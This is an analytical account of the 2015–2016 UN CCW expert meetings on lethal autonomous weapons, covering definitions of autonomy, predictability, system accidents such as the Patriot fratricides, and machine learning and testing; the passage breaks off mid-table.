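# Autonomy, predictability and machine learning at the UN meetings on autonomous weapons, 2015–2016

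## The meetings and what the experts meant by autonomy

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty under which states ban or restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The convention is a framework, and its five protocols contain the rules on particular weapons. States can add a protocol when a new weapon worries them, as they did in 1995 for blinding lasers, before any army had fielded one. In 2014 the parties began to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which are, roughly, weapons that can find and attack a target without a person choosing it. The parties had no agreed definition of LAWS, which was much of the reason they invited experts.

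Four days of talks in May 2014 were followed by two longer meetings in Geneva, on 13–17 April 2015 and 11–15 April 2016. Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany chaired both. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the 2015 mandate allowed up to five days to discuss questions about emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems. It gave no power to negotiate. UNODA records that the 2016 mandate also allowed the meeting to agree by consensus on recommendations for the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that December.

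Wareham counted 90 states at the 2015 meeting (*Report on Activities*, 2015) and 94 at the 2016 meeting (*Report on Activities*, 2016). Morley (2015), in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes*, put the 2015 figure at 88. Wareham's reports summarise each expert's talk in a line or two. She also had a side in the debate, as coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban.

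Biontino wrote a report on each meeting in a personal capacity. The 2015 report (CCW/MSP/2015/3) is 27 pages long. States did not negotiate these reports, so a statement in them shows only that someone at the meeting held that view. States did agree on the 2016 recommendations, which are in a separate document.

The table lists the sessions that dealt with technology, definitions or testing. Names follow UNODA's programme for the 2015 meeting and UNODA (2016) for the second.

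| Date | Session | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2015 | Technical issues | Stuart Russell, Andrea Omicini, Paul Scharre |
| 14 April 2015 | Technical issues (continued) | Elizabeth Quintana, Heather Roff, Wolfgang Richter, Frédéric Vanderhaegen, Darren Ansell |
| 14 April 2015 | Characteristics of LAWS | Maya Brehm, Marcel Dickow, Neil Davison, Nehal Bhuta |
| 15 April 2015 | Characteristics of LAWS (continued) | Pekka Appelqvist, Giovanni Sartor, Jason Millar, Sybille Bauer, Caitríona McLeish |
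| 11 April 2016 | Mapping autonomy | David Hyunchul Shim, Vincent Boulanin, Heather M. Roff, Markus Höpflinger, Didier Danet, Leon Kester |
| 12 April 2016 | Towards a working definition of LAWS | Gro Nystuen, Chris Jenks, Lucy Suchman, Wendell Wallach |
| 12 April 2016 | Towards a working definition (continued) | Anja Dahlmann, Richard Moyes, Merel Ekelhof, Dan Saxon |
| 13 April 2016 | Humanitarian law (continued), including testing and verification | Robin Geiß, Cecile Hellestveit, Roberta Arnold, Martin Hagstrøm |

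### Autonomy in which task?

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, spoke on the first afternoon in 2015. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots introduced him as co-author of the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. In his talk, printed as CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), Scharre objected to calling a whole system autonomous or not autonomous, because the word combines three things that can vary separately.

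One dimension of autonomy is the relation between the human and the machine. In a semi-autonomous system, the machine stops and waits for a person to act before it continues, so the human is "in the loop". In a supervised autonomous system, the machine continues unless a person intervenes, so the human is "on the loop". In a fully autonomous system, the person cannot intervene and is "out of the loop". The second dimension is the machine's intelligence. People use "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" for increasing degrees of complexity, but no clear line divides them. Scharre gave most weight to the third dimension, the task. A self-driving car stops, goes and changes lanes by itself, and may pick the route, while a person chooses the destination. Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop therefore has to be judged separately for each task.

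Scharre's own example compared a toaster with a mine, two very simple machines, neither more intelligent than the other. They differ mainly in their tasks, since a toaster browns bread and a mine explodes when somebody steps on it. To a lesser degree, they also differ in whether a person can intervene, because a cook can stop the toaster early but nobody can stop the blast once the mine is triggered.

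The mine is also a problem for Scharre's definition. He defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once a human has activated it, selects and engages targets on its own, and he added that it need not be very intelligent. Read literally, this includes the mine, since no human picks the particular person who steps on it. Scharre called the mine "automatic" and did not elaborate. The definition excludes the mine only if a pressure switch does not "select" anything, but that reading adds some requirement of intelligence to a definition meant to work without one.

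A homing missile is far more sophisticated than a mine, but unlike with a mine, a person chooses its target. Nobody controls the missile after launch, so the human is out of the loop for steering, and militaries have used weapons like this for more than seventy years. A human is still in the loop for deciding what to attack, because a person launches the missile at a specific target. Its seeker generally has a narrow field of view, and it has little ability to loiter in search of another target.

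Missile defences can make that decision themselves, under supervision. Rockets and missiles can arrive too fast and in too great a number for human operators, so the system has a mode in which it selects and fires at them by itself. Scharre counted at least 30 countries that already had defences of this kind, including active protection systems on ground vehicles, and called them autonomous weapons "of a limited type". In his argument, the important limits are that these systems guard fixed sites or vehicles with people in them and that an operator can intervene. If the software doesn't respond to the operator's command, somebody can physically disable the machine, which would not be possible on an uncrewed submarine a thousand miles from port.

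Scharre said a military might want to go further to gain speed or because it feared that rivals would get there first. He also discussed the loss of communications, but his argument was narrower than the usual one. A drone with no link to its base can still strike fixed targets that people approved beforehand, as a cruise missile does. A person could approve a newly found target over a connection no better than a 56K modem. A drone needs to choose targets without a person's approval only if it has no link at all and has been sent to hunt moving targets or must defend itself.

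Scharre's count seems to conflict with what governments said. In 2016, according to Wareham, at least sixteen states, including the United States, Russia, Israel and the United Kingdom, affirmed that LAWS did not exist. CNAS had told the 2015 meeting that weapons able to select targets without human intervention were already in use. The disagreement was about terminology, since everybody in the room knew of the missile defences but many states reserved the term LAWS for something more advanced. Ford (2016), who spoke at the second meeting and later co-wrote an account of it, remarked that the discussion seemed to focus on prospective systems, and that what counted as prospective would soon change.

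Stuart Russell, the artificial intelligence researcher on Scharre's panel, thought autonomy easy to define. Andrea Omicini, a computer scientist from Bologna and the panel's other speaker, gave a reason to doubt this. Omicini treated autonomous systems as multi-agent systems, which are software made up of many interacting programs, each with its own job. Autonomy can then be distributed, meaning that the behaviour of the whole system results from the interaction and no single component determines it. Omicini wanted distributed autonomy in weapons investigated because it might affect responsibility and liability. For example, one drone might spot a vehicle, a second classify it, and a third fire because the other two agree. Scharre's question of whether a person or the machine is doing the task is framed for a single machine, but here three drones share the task.

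Omicini developed the subject with the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor, who spoke two days later. In *The Autonomy of Technological Systems and Responsibilities for their Use*, Sartor and Omicini (2016) also divide autonomy into three dimensions and argue that a system can rank high on one and low on another. One dimension is cognitive architecture, which covers how far a system adapts and how far it pursues goals. Their dimensions differ from Scharre's, but the practical advice is the same, to distrust any single score for autonomy.

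### Mapping what existed

In 2016 the organisers tried a more empirical approach. Ambassador Alice Guitton of France chaired a panel meant to map current developments in civilian and military autonomy, with case studies from sea, air and land.

Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) presented a project that had just begun. *Mapping the debate on LAWS at the CCW* (Boulanin 2016) describes it as a one-year study of the technological and industrial developments behind increasing autonomy in weapons. According to Wareham's report, he promised "an evidence-based picture" at the panel. The project's first publication, SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2016), appeared that December. It was a primer for delegates, most of whom were still working out what "autonomy" was and how far it should concern them. It sorts the autonomous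 functions of military systems into general categories and gives examples of systems that select and engage targets without direct human involvement.

Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen published the full results, with a dataset of existing systems, in November 2017. They found that the weapons able to find and attack targets on their own were mostly defensive. The defensive weapons worked under human supervision and fired unaided only when an attack left people too little time to respond. This supports Scharre's description from two years earlier. The one offensive type in the dataset was the loitering weapon, which flies over an area until it finds something to hit. Even with loitering weapons, people set the area, the flight time and the category of target in advance.

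Heather Roff, then at Oxford and Arizona State University, surveyed weapons that militaries already had and gave examples of autonomy in their "critical functions", a phrase from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). At an earlier expert meeting, the ICRC had defined autonomous weapons as those that can independently select and attack targets, and had listed the critical functions as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. The phrase also appears in the subtitle of the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of a second meeting, held a month before the CCW talks, where Roff also spoke. A survey like hers matters because it treats autonomy in targeting as something that existing weapons have to different degrees and acquired at different times. Egypt asked the panel why a ban should be difficult if everyone agreed that LAWS did not exist. The obvious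 reply is that a ban on selecting and attacking targets without a human would have to address equipment that many of the states present already owned.

Wareham's report gives each of the other speakers one sentence. Markus Höpflinger, from the Swiss defence department, talked about "teaming" between humans and machines, and about mobility, endurance and swarms, which are groups of machines that coordinate with each other. Teaming and swarms are hard to combine, because nobody can work with two hundred robots the way they can with one. Dan Saxon, who spoke on definitions the next day, asked how far swarm technology could go before human-machine teamwork became meaningless. David Hyunchul Shim of the South Korean university KAIST described the worldwide turn to drones, and Leon Kester's talk dealt partly with systems that learn.

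Didier Danet, of the French military academy at Saint-Cyr, offered a definition under which the system must move freely, be able to target and fire a lethal weapon, and operate in total autonomy. Requiring movement excludes mines and fixed missile batteries. It is less clear whether there is a good reason to exclude them, since a fixed sentry gun can kill the wrong person as surely as a mobile one.

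### Critical functions or situational awareness

Before the 2016 meeting, Biontino had circulated questions, including whether a set of indicators could measure a weapon's level of autonomy. Chris Jenks, who taught law at Southern Methodist University, answered that attempts to quantify levels of autonomy were "unhelpful" and that states should look at the critical functions. He asked what there was to worry about beyond selecting and engaging targets. A vehicle's ability to refuel itself, navigate or diagnose its own faults does not call for a treaty.

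One argument for this is that an overall score adds up functions of very different moral weight. A reconnaissance drone that takes off, flies, refuels and lands unaided would score high although it cannot hurt anyone, while a crude gun whose only autonomous function is choosing whom to shoot would score low. According to a summary held by UNODA, delegations at the formal talks in 2018 made the same point, observing that a highly autonomous machine can have no autonomy in its critical functions, while a semi-autonomous one can have a great deal.

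Anja Dahlmann, of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, defended a modest form of measurement that same afternoon. She described a project on multidimensional risk assessment and suggested using numerical indicators to define certain risks, combined with a qualitative standard such as meaningful human control, the proposed rule that people must keep real control over individual attacks. Jenks's objection applies less to this proposal than to a single scale, because separate indicators need not be averaged together.

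Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University who had spent twenty years at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, agreed that selection was the function to focus on. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, Suchman (2016) argued that a machine could never perform it lawfully.

A soldier's autonomy consists in acting according to rules, including those of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. These rules never state all the conditions for their use, so soldiers have to judge whether a case is the kind the rule was meant to cover. That takes situational awareness, an understanding of what is going on around them. For a machine to be autonomous, by contrast, its designers have to specify unambiguously the conditions under which it will act. IHL's principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians,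 but the law supplies no specification that a programmer could use. The 1977 Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant.

She argued that better sensors do not solve this problem. A camera or heat sensor may detect a human being, but not whether that person is wounded, surrendering or about to shoot. Recognising uniforms does not help when fighters don't wear them. Matching faces or gaits requires either a database of known people or a profile, and profiles produce false positives. She concluded that lethal autonomous weapons violate IHL and that states should prohibit them.

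She wrote that there was no empirical sign of progress on situational awareness, which supports the view that the problem had not yet been solved, but not her own position that it was unsolvable. CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), delivered to the same meeting, argued against this kind of reasoning, saying that bans based on the state of technology "make little sense" because technology improves. Suchman's answer was that those who want the weapon should show that it can discriminate. The chair's 2015 report had recorded the view that machines might one day meet the requirements, and she replied that this was not an evidence-based statement of fact.

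A decade later, CNAS has turned out to be right about the technology. Suchman's argument assumed that designers must write out the conditions, and she held that machine learning did not change this because learning programs still depended on specified data formats. But current models learn from examples to describe scenes they have never encountered, and they follow loosely worded instructions that nobody has turned into rules. Her point about the law still stands. Whether a farmer with a rifle is a fighter or a man guarding his goats depends on what he has been doing and what he is about to do, and an image may show neither. His enemies and his friends also have good reason to mislead whoever is looking. Suchman herself said that human soldiers face these difficulties too, so the difficulties show that the judgment is hard, but not that only a person could make it. She needs her further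 claim, that someone must be answerable for the judgment, to show that.

Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition in service since the 1990s, shows how far apart Jenks and Suchman were. It searches an area for radar emissions and dives on their source. Under Jenks's test, its flying and navigating can be set aside. If the crew launched it against a radar they had already located, a human selected the target, and the Harpy is close to a homing missile. If they sent it to patrol a valley and destroy any hostile radar that switched on, the munition selected the target. These answers are usable, but they depend heavily on what "select" means. Many cases fall between these two and differ only in the size of the area and the hours in the air. Navigation also matters, since where the munition flies determines what it can find. Jenks wanted to avoid grading, but his test still requires a judgment about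 how much searching amounts to selection.

Suchman restricted her argument to human targets, including vehicles and buildings with people in them, and set aside defensive systems that react to an unambiguous signal from an unmanned device posing an imminent threat. The Harpy does react to a clear signal, but her argument still covers it because it is an offensive weapon and a radar station usually has a crew. Her objection would be that an emission can identify the type of radar without revealing that the radar now stands beside a clinic. A commander may have checked the area before launch, but that check becomes more out of date the longer the Harpy flies.

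The two tests differ most over a munition with a video link and a switch, so that an operator can either approve each attack or let the weapon attack alone. Jenks's approach would mean judging each mode separately, and the mode in which the operator approves targets would raise no objection. For Suchman, autonomy is a threshold that a system crosses once human control is no longer a built-in requirement, so this weapon has crossed it whichever mode the operator has selected.

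## Predictability and reliability of complex systems

Suchman argued that a machine cannot judge who is a lawful target. Wendell Wallach of Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, who spoke on the same panel on 12 April 2016, warned that even a weapon that could nearly always judge correctly might occasionally do something nobody expected, and so violate IHL without anyone intending it. UNODA's programme lists "predictability" for that panel, alongside autonomy and critical functions.

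### Reliable but not predictable

Engineers have long judged weapons by their reliability, which is how consistently a system performs its function without failure under stated conditions. They fire the weapon many times, count the failures and keep records once it is in service. Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, accepted that this gives some certainty about automated weapons. Software is less certain because companies often release it with thousands of errors, known and unknown. He thought the older standard was no longer enough for computers and robots that were becoming more autonomous and beginning to learn. A failure count is informative only if the conditions can be stated, and a machine that responds to its surroundings may encounter conditions that nobody anticipated.

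He therefore defined predictability separately. A weapon is predictable if, within the limits of the task its designers had in mind, it behaves as people anticipated and produces the result they intended. Only the laws of physics are absolutely predictable. Everything else is predictable to some degree, which could in theory be expressed as a probability, and an unexpected event or force can upset even a highly predictable system.

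A weapon can be reliable without being predictable. A well-made landmine explodes nearly every time somebody steps on it, but the army that laid it cannot foresee who that will be, or in which year. A stock of old shells, by contrast, is unreliable but fairly predictable if the gunners know that about one in five won't explode, and they can fire extra ones to compensate.

The mine also shows a problem with Wallach's definition, which covers both behaviour and result. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, counted mines among the devices whose responses are easy to predict. He was right about the mechanism, but whether the result is the intended one depends on how the army describes the task. A mine that kills a farmer has done what its owners intended if the task is to stop anybody from crossing a strip of ground, but not if the task is to kill enemy soldiers. Owners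 could therefore make a weapon look more predictable by describing its task more loosely.

### From occasional surprises to a prohibition

Wallach argued that autonomous systems are best understood as complex adaptive systems, which have many interacting parts and adjust to their surroundings. Such systems occasionally act unpredictably. They can pass tipping points at which the whole system reorganises itself, and can behave in ways that are hard or impossible to explain. Most of these unpredictable actions need not kill anyone, but Wallach said that if a system can fire a weapon, even a low-risk one will occasionally kill non-combatants, or start or escalate a conflict. He concluded that states should prohibit LAWS broadly, with perhaps a few exceptions.

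The starting claim does not fit every weapon the delegates had in mind. The Harpy, for instance, needs very little adaptation to find a radar. The claim is more plausible if "the system" includes the crew, other aircraft nearby and an enemy trying to fool the weapon.

Scharre called it a common misunderstanding to conclude that complex autonomous systems are "unpredictable". They may behave predictably and safely under most conditions, but people cannot verify this for all conditions, so operators are less sure where the failures begin. Wallach spoke only of occasional surprises and probably would not have disagreed, but the difference in emphasis affects policy. Operators can keep a weapon away from the conditions in which it fails if those conditions are unusual and recognisable, but not if failures can occur anywhere.

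Wallach compared weapons by risk, defined in the usual way as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences. Suppose, for illustration, that two autonomous weapons each attack the wrong target once in 10,000 missions, and that an error kills three people if the weapon is a machine gun and 30,000 if it is a ballistic missile. The two weapons are equally predictable, but the expected loss per mission is 0.0003 deaths for the gun and 3 for the missile. To be no riskier than the gun, the missile would need a failure rate of one in 100 million. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, demonstrating a rate that low would take about 300 million launches without an error.

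Scharre refined the second half of this calculation. He used "damage potential" for the harm that a failing weapon can do before a person can correct it. It depends on what the weapon carries, how fast it fires, how far it ranges and how long it takes somebody to step in. He compared weapons that might share the same radar-seeking software and the same fault:

- The HARM, a homing missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew has chosen, so few wrong targets can come into its view.
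- The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, and nobody may be able to recall it, but it can destroy only one wrong target.
- A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles might fly for 8 to 24 hours and go on hitting wrong targets until it had none left.

Identical weapons also run identical software. Scharre therefore wanted militaries to add up the damage potential of every copy in operation at once.

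This reasoning makes a strong case for banning the most destructive weapons and a much weaker one for banning the rest. Wallach said that states must prohibit autonomous ballistic missiles and autonomous submarines that can launch nuclear warheads. To apply the argument to a machine gun, he would have needed to compare the machine's unexpected actions with the mistakes of the soldier it would replace, and he did not. He favored a wider ban partly because engineers can add lethal autonomy to any weapon, so he warned states against judging the whole class by its first modest examples. He also relied on legal and ethical objections, and the case for banning small weapons depends mainly on these.

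### How complex systems fail

Wallach gave five reasons why complex adaptive systems fail:

1. People make errors or are incompetent.
2. The design has flaws or vulnerabilities.
3. A "normal accident" occurs, which is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a disaster in which nobody does anything wrong.
4. People misjudge how likely a rare event is.
5. A "black swan" arrives, meaning a rare event with a huge impact that nobody had even recognised as possible.

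Scharre's report gives examples of several of these problems. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment, all their onboard computer systems shut down. Everybody knew where the date line was, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there. At Fukushima in 2011, engineers had protected the backup generators with 30-foot walls, but a tsunami of more than 40 feet disabled twelve of the thirteen. Misjudged and unimagined events also make the risk calculation less reliable, because somebody entered the wrong probability for them or none at all.

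At the 2015 meeting, Darren Ansell listed causes of software failure, which Wareham summarised as false or missing requirements, incorrect algorithms or code, inadequate testing, incorrect or unexpected use, and vulnerability to cyber attack. A missing requirement is the hardest of these to catch by measuring reliability. A weapon's software can meet its specification every time and still kill a surrendering tank crew because nobody specified how to recognise surrender.

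Coding errors can at least be counted. Scharre cited an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines, which rigorous testing had in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines of code, so even at the lower rates it would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. NASA eliminated errors from the space shuttle's code, but that code had only about 500,000 lines and the work took teams of engineers.

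According to Perrow, any system that is both complex and "tightly coupled" would have normal accidents even without such errors. Tightly coupled parts have no slack between them, so trouble in one passes straight to the next. His standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. The reactor overheated and shut itself down. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and failed to close again, and its indicator failed too. All this took thirteen seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to discover that the relief valve was stuck open.

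John Borrie of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) applied this thinking to weapons. In *Unintentional risks* (2016), his slides for a side event on the first day of the 2016 meeting, he defined his subject as the risks that arise if LAWS do not behave as their designers and operators intend. In the plenary on 15 April, according to Wareham, he spoke of "unintentional risks and system accidents". UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) treats the subject more fully. Its main concern is hidden interactions, which operators can infer but not observe. At Three Mile Island, the operators disbelieved some correct readings because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant could work.

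UNIDIR added that safety features can cause accidents. A backup gives the system more parts that can interact, makes it harder to understand and encourages people to take more risks. Delegates at the CCW had been discussing the human in the loop as a backup for the machine, or the machine as a backup for the human. Neither arrangement works well if the human poorly understands what the machine is doing.

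According to a rival school, high-reliability theory, organisations can run very hazardous technology extremely safely if they design and manage themselves well. Its examples are aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, which have fewer accidents than expected. UNIDIR replied that safety is only one of a military's aims. A commander may prefer radio silence to being able to monitor a weapon and shut it down. A commander may also not want the weapon to be too predictable, because the enemy could then learn to counter it.

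Neither theory provides a failure rate. Anything with some chance of failing will fail eventually, and people accept that risk when they fly. Perrow concluded that with some systems we must live with the risk, shut them down or radically redesign them, depending on how bad the accidents are. The experts' agreement on the subject is also weaker evidence than it seems, because their work was not fully independent. Scharre thanked Borrie for comments on his report, UNIDIR thanked Ansell, Scharre and Wallach for taking part in an expert meeting, and Wallach, Scharre and UNIDIR all relied on Perrow.

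The best military evidence comes from the Patriot, an American air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March a Patriot mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft should have prevented the mistake, but it performed badly, as it had in many exercises. The operator, who had to approve each shot, accepted the Patriot's identification, and the shot killed the Tornado's crew.

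The Army then kept its Patriots on standby. On 2 April a battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the system to "ready", unaware or forgetting that it was in automatic firing mode. It fired an interceptor, which hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Army investigators could not explain why the interceptor hit the aircraft.

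These two errors made up 18 per cent of the Patriot's eleven engagements, a rate that Army investigators called unacceptable. But sixty batteries were operating while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so there were potentially millions of occasions for such an error. A single reliability figure would therefore leave out either the Patriot's very high error rate per engagement or its very low error rate per encounter with an aircraft.

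Frédéric Vanderhaegen had spoken in 2015 about "dissonance". According to Wareham's one-sentence account, dissonance makes autonomous weapons unstable by affecting knowledge, availability or prescription in a system. The second shooting looks like a case of dissonance in knowledge, because what the operator thought "ready" meant conflicted with what the machine would do.

Scharre concluded that people limit the damage even when they fail to prevent the first mistake. The Patriot crews stopped firing, whereas a fully autonomous system might have continued until it ran out of missiles. He added that different people make different mistakes, while copies of a program all make the same ones. The Tornado case only partly supports him. The Army's own investigation criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question", and people who all defer to the same machine will make the same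 mistakes. UNIDIR feared that operators would be blamed unfairly for the failures of systems they could not reasonably understand. A working paper that UNODA (2019) published for the later talks warns that human supervision does not solve every problem, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much.

### When opposing systems meet

Unlike a nuclear plant, which everyone involved wants to run safely, a weapon faces an enemy. One state might program its patrol drones to move closer when they detect jamming, while its rival programs its defences to jam harder when drones approach. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they form a loop that brings the two sides to very close range. Neither state could have found this in testing, because neither knew the other's rule. States have good reason to keep such rules secret, since an enemy who can predict a weapon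 can also trick it. In *ICRAC second statement on security to the 2016 UN CCW Expert Meeting*, posted by Sauer (2016), Jürgen Altmann of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) connected this danger with Borrie's hidden interactions.

The usual comparison is with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly a tenth of its value within minutes. According to the first official report, which Scharre summarised, an automated program sold in twenty minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell, and high-speed trading programs reacted to the sale and to one another. Other researchers disputed this account, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Most analysts agree that the algorithms at least made the crash worse.

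Writing in The New Atlantis (2015), Mark Gubrud of ICRAC warned of a "flash war" resembling the 2010 stock market flash crash. He pointed out that the market recovered most of its losses, which a war between nuclear powers would not allow. Scharre noted that no outside authority can halt a war the way stock exchanges' circuit breakers halt trading when prices fall too fast. More than a thousand of these circuit breakers tripped on one day in August 2015.

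The comparison with automated trading shows that rival systems can produce an outcome that none of their owners wanted, faster than people can respond, but it gives little indication of how often weapons would do so. Trading programs interact constantly, while the weapons of hostile states might interact rarely, which would mean fewer chances for an accident but also fewer chances to learn from small ones. Scharre proposed that states negotiate "rules of the road" for armed autonomous systems. Gubrud asked whether such talks would not amount to legalising the systems.

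### Limits on place, time and target

CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on Technical Issues* (2015), delivered on 14 April, addressed much of this a year before Wallach spoke. The think tank granted that LAWS might strike a military target in a civilian setting and proposed restricting how militaries use them. Militaries could confine the weapons to places without civilians, such as under the sea. Designers could limit how long a weapon operates and over what area, and could restrict its targets to military hardware. CNAS also wanted strict testing under realistic conditions and clear procedures for operators.

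These limits mainly address Wallach's premise that surprises will be harmful. A weapon that malfunctions for ten minutes over empty water does less harm than one that malfunctions for a day over a city. The limits also make a weapon somewhat more predictable, because a simple environment contains fewer things that its designers failed to foresee. In a collection from UNODA (2017), Neil Davison of the ICRC gave a legal reason for limiting area and time. If a weapon searches widely and for long without supervision, the commander will not know exactly where or when it will attack, even if it works perfectly, and so may be unable to judge whether the attack is lawful.

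These limits do not address the claim about complex systems. A boundary enforced by software can fail along with the rest of the system, though a physical limit such as a small fuel tank is less likely to fail. A weapon that attacks only military hardware can still hit a tank beside a school, or a friendly tank. Keeping civilians out of range also does not prevent escalation. CNAS gave the undersea domain as an example of where LAWS could be acceptable, but a submarine sunk there by mistake could still start a war. Wallach's list of weapons that states must prohibit included an autonomous submarine with nuclear warheads, and keeping civilians away from the submarine would not protect them from those warheads.

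## Systems that learn, and how to test them

Limits on area, time and targets help a commander foresee what a weapon will do only if the weapon keeps behaving as it did in testing. In April 2015 Ireland asked the technical panel about machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. According to Wareham, the delegation asked whether a weapon could learn something that led to unintended consequences, and whether the learning itself was dangerous. A year later Algeria asked about machines that adapt to changing environments and exercise judgment.

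### What the delegates heard about learning

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the leading textbook on artificial intelligence, had introduced the subject the day before Ireland's question. He described deep learning, in which a large network of simple calculating units is shown many examples and adjusts its internal numbers until its answers are right. By Gubrud's account in The New Atlantis, Russell told the delegates that computers had reached human level at recognising faces and a thousand categories of object, and surpassed it at controlling aircraft. With cameras that take a thousand frames a second, they could do this in cycles of about a millisecond. He also showed film of small four-rotor drones building something together, with all the work scheduled by algorithms.

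Russell complained that people pictured killer robots as gleaming metal humanoids, which would be "embarrassingly slow, inaccurate, and ineffective" compared with what engineers could soon build. He expected small flying drones. They can't carry much, but they can aim at vulnerable parts of the body, so a gram of explosive would be enough. He said the limits on such weapons would come from physics rather than artificial intelligence. He wanted delegates to ask where the arms race would end, not only whether the next few weapons were acceptable. In remarks published in eeNews Europe's *AI expert say no to autonomous killer robots*, he predicted "platforms deployed in the millions" that would leave people "utterly defenceless".

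Gubrud pointed out that humans recognise far more than a thousand kinds of object. Processing frames faster also makes mistakes more frequent. On Russell's figures, a recogniser that processes a thousand frames a second and is wrong once in a million frames makes a mistake about every 17 minutes. Designers can make the weapon wait until many frames agree, which removes random errors. Waiting doesn't help much if the program mistakes a certain tractor for a tank, because it will probably do so in every frame.

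Much of the forecast has come true. In 2023 a drone from the University of Zurich beat champion human pilots in races, and by 2025 Russia and Ukraine were each making small drones by the million. But people have piloted most of the drones in their war, and Russell (2022) did not count remotely piloted aircraft as autonomous weapons. Some of these drones use image recognition to stay on a target for the last few hundred metres after the pilot has chosen it, so jamming does not save the target. Soldiers have found partial defences, including jammers, nets and shotguns, so "utterly defenceless" was too strong.

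In 2016 Leon Kester of TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, discussed learning together with "self-adaptation", which are useful to distinguish. A drone that tilts into a crosswind is adapting to its surroundings, but it will tilt the same way in the same wind tomorrow. If it also learns, it may respond differently tomorrow because of what happened today.

Some delegates also conflated learning with autonomy. Egypt, in Wareham's summary, said that an artificial intelligence that learns would be fully autonomous, and that the lack of empirical evidence made it unlikely anyone would ever build one. Learning programs were already common in 2016, and most did tasks no more dangerous than sorting photographs. A mine attacks without a human decision but does not learn.

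Noel Sharkey, who chaired ICRAC, used the discussion after Kester's panel to address some myths about artificial intelligence and machine learning. A month earlier, at the ICRC's expert meeting, which kept speakers anonymous, a participant had addressed a common one by explaining that machine learning has little to do with human learning. A machine may learn to recognise an image, but only from images it has "seen" before, and it has no human understanding of what the object is. This description fits current models less well than the recognisers of 2016, because current models connect images with a great deal of other knowledge. It still explains why a recogniser can do very well on familiar pictures and then fail on an unfamiliar one that a child would get right.

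### Frozen systems and systems that go on learning

The same participant said that a machine can learn before or during operation. For testing, this timing matters more than whether the machine learned at all. Engineers usually train a program, fix its internal numbers, test that version and install copies of it. The program is then "frozen" until the engineers send out another version. A program that learns after deployment keeps changing, so the version soldiers use can differ from the one testers approved.

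As an example of progress, Wallach told delegates that deep learning had recently beaten the world's best player of the board game Go. The program, AlphaGo, had defeated Lee Sedol a month before. Its makers at DeepMind had frozen it before the match, so it learned nothing from one game to the next. It still surprised people in the fourth game, when Lee played a move it had rated as very unlikely and it responded badly and lost. Freezing a program makes its behaviour repeatable, but does not show in advance what it will do in an untested position.

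Repeatability is still very useful because, after a wrongful attack, investigators can feed the recorded sensor data into the same version of the weapon and see what it does. If the weapon has been learning, they also need a record of its exact state at the time of the attack. Scharre worried that identical weapons share identical faults. Learning in use would gradually remove that problem, but the copies of a tested weapon would become slightly different weapons that nobody has tested.

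Some designs fall in between. A speaker at the ICRC's meeting described research on target recognition software that would learn new targets in real time and add them to the weapon's onboard library. The speaker thought this would be very difficult to achieve. The recogniser itself might stay unchanged while its list of targets grew. In April 2018, according to a summary held by UNODA, delegations raised the more general worry that self-learning might enable a machine "to redefine targets".

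Developers generally describe the image recognition on Ukrainian drones as frozen. They collect footage from the front, retrain the program and distribute a new version. The war has therefore created pressure to change versions often, and the frequency of such changes was also part of Wallach's argument.

### Wallach's case against retesting

Wallach argued that only exhaustive testing can establish whether a complex adaptive system will behave unpredictably, and that such testing is very expensive or impossible. Each corrected error or new feature can alter the system's behaviour, so the system needs extensive testing again. He said no military could bear the time and expense of doing this for systems that engineers keep upgrading. Learning adds to the problem because each new task or strategy can also change behaviour, and learning can alter "the very algorithm that processes the information".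 He concluded that retesting a constantly learning system is impossible and that fielding one is "foolhardy".

He did not separate frozen systems from the rest, and his steps apply to them unevenly.

| Wallach's step | Frozen system | System that learns in use |
|---|---|---|
| Only exhaustive testing can rule out surprises | Applies | Applies |
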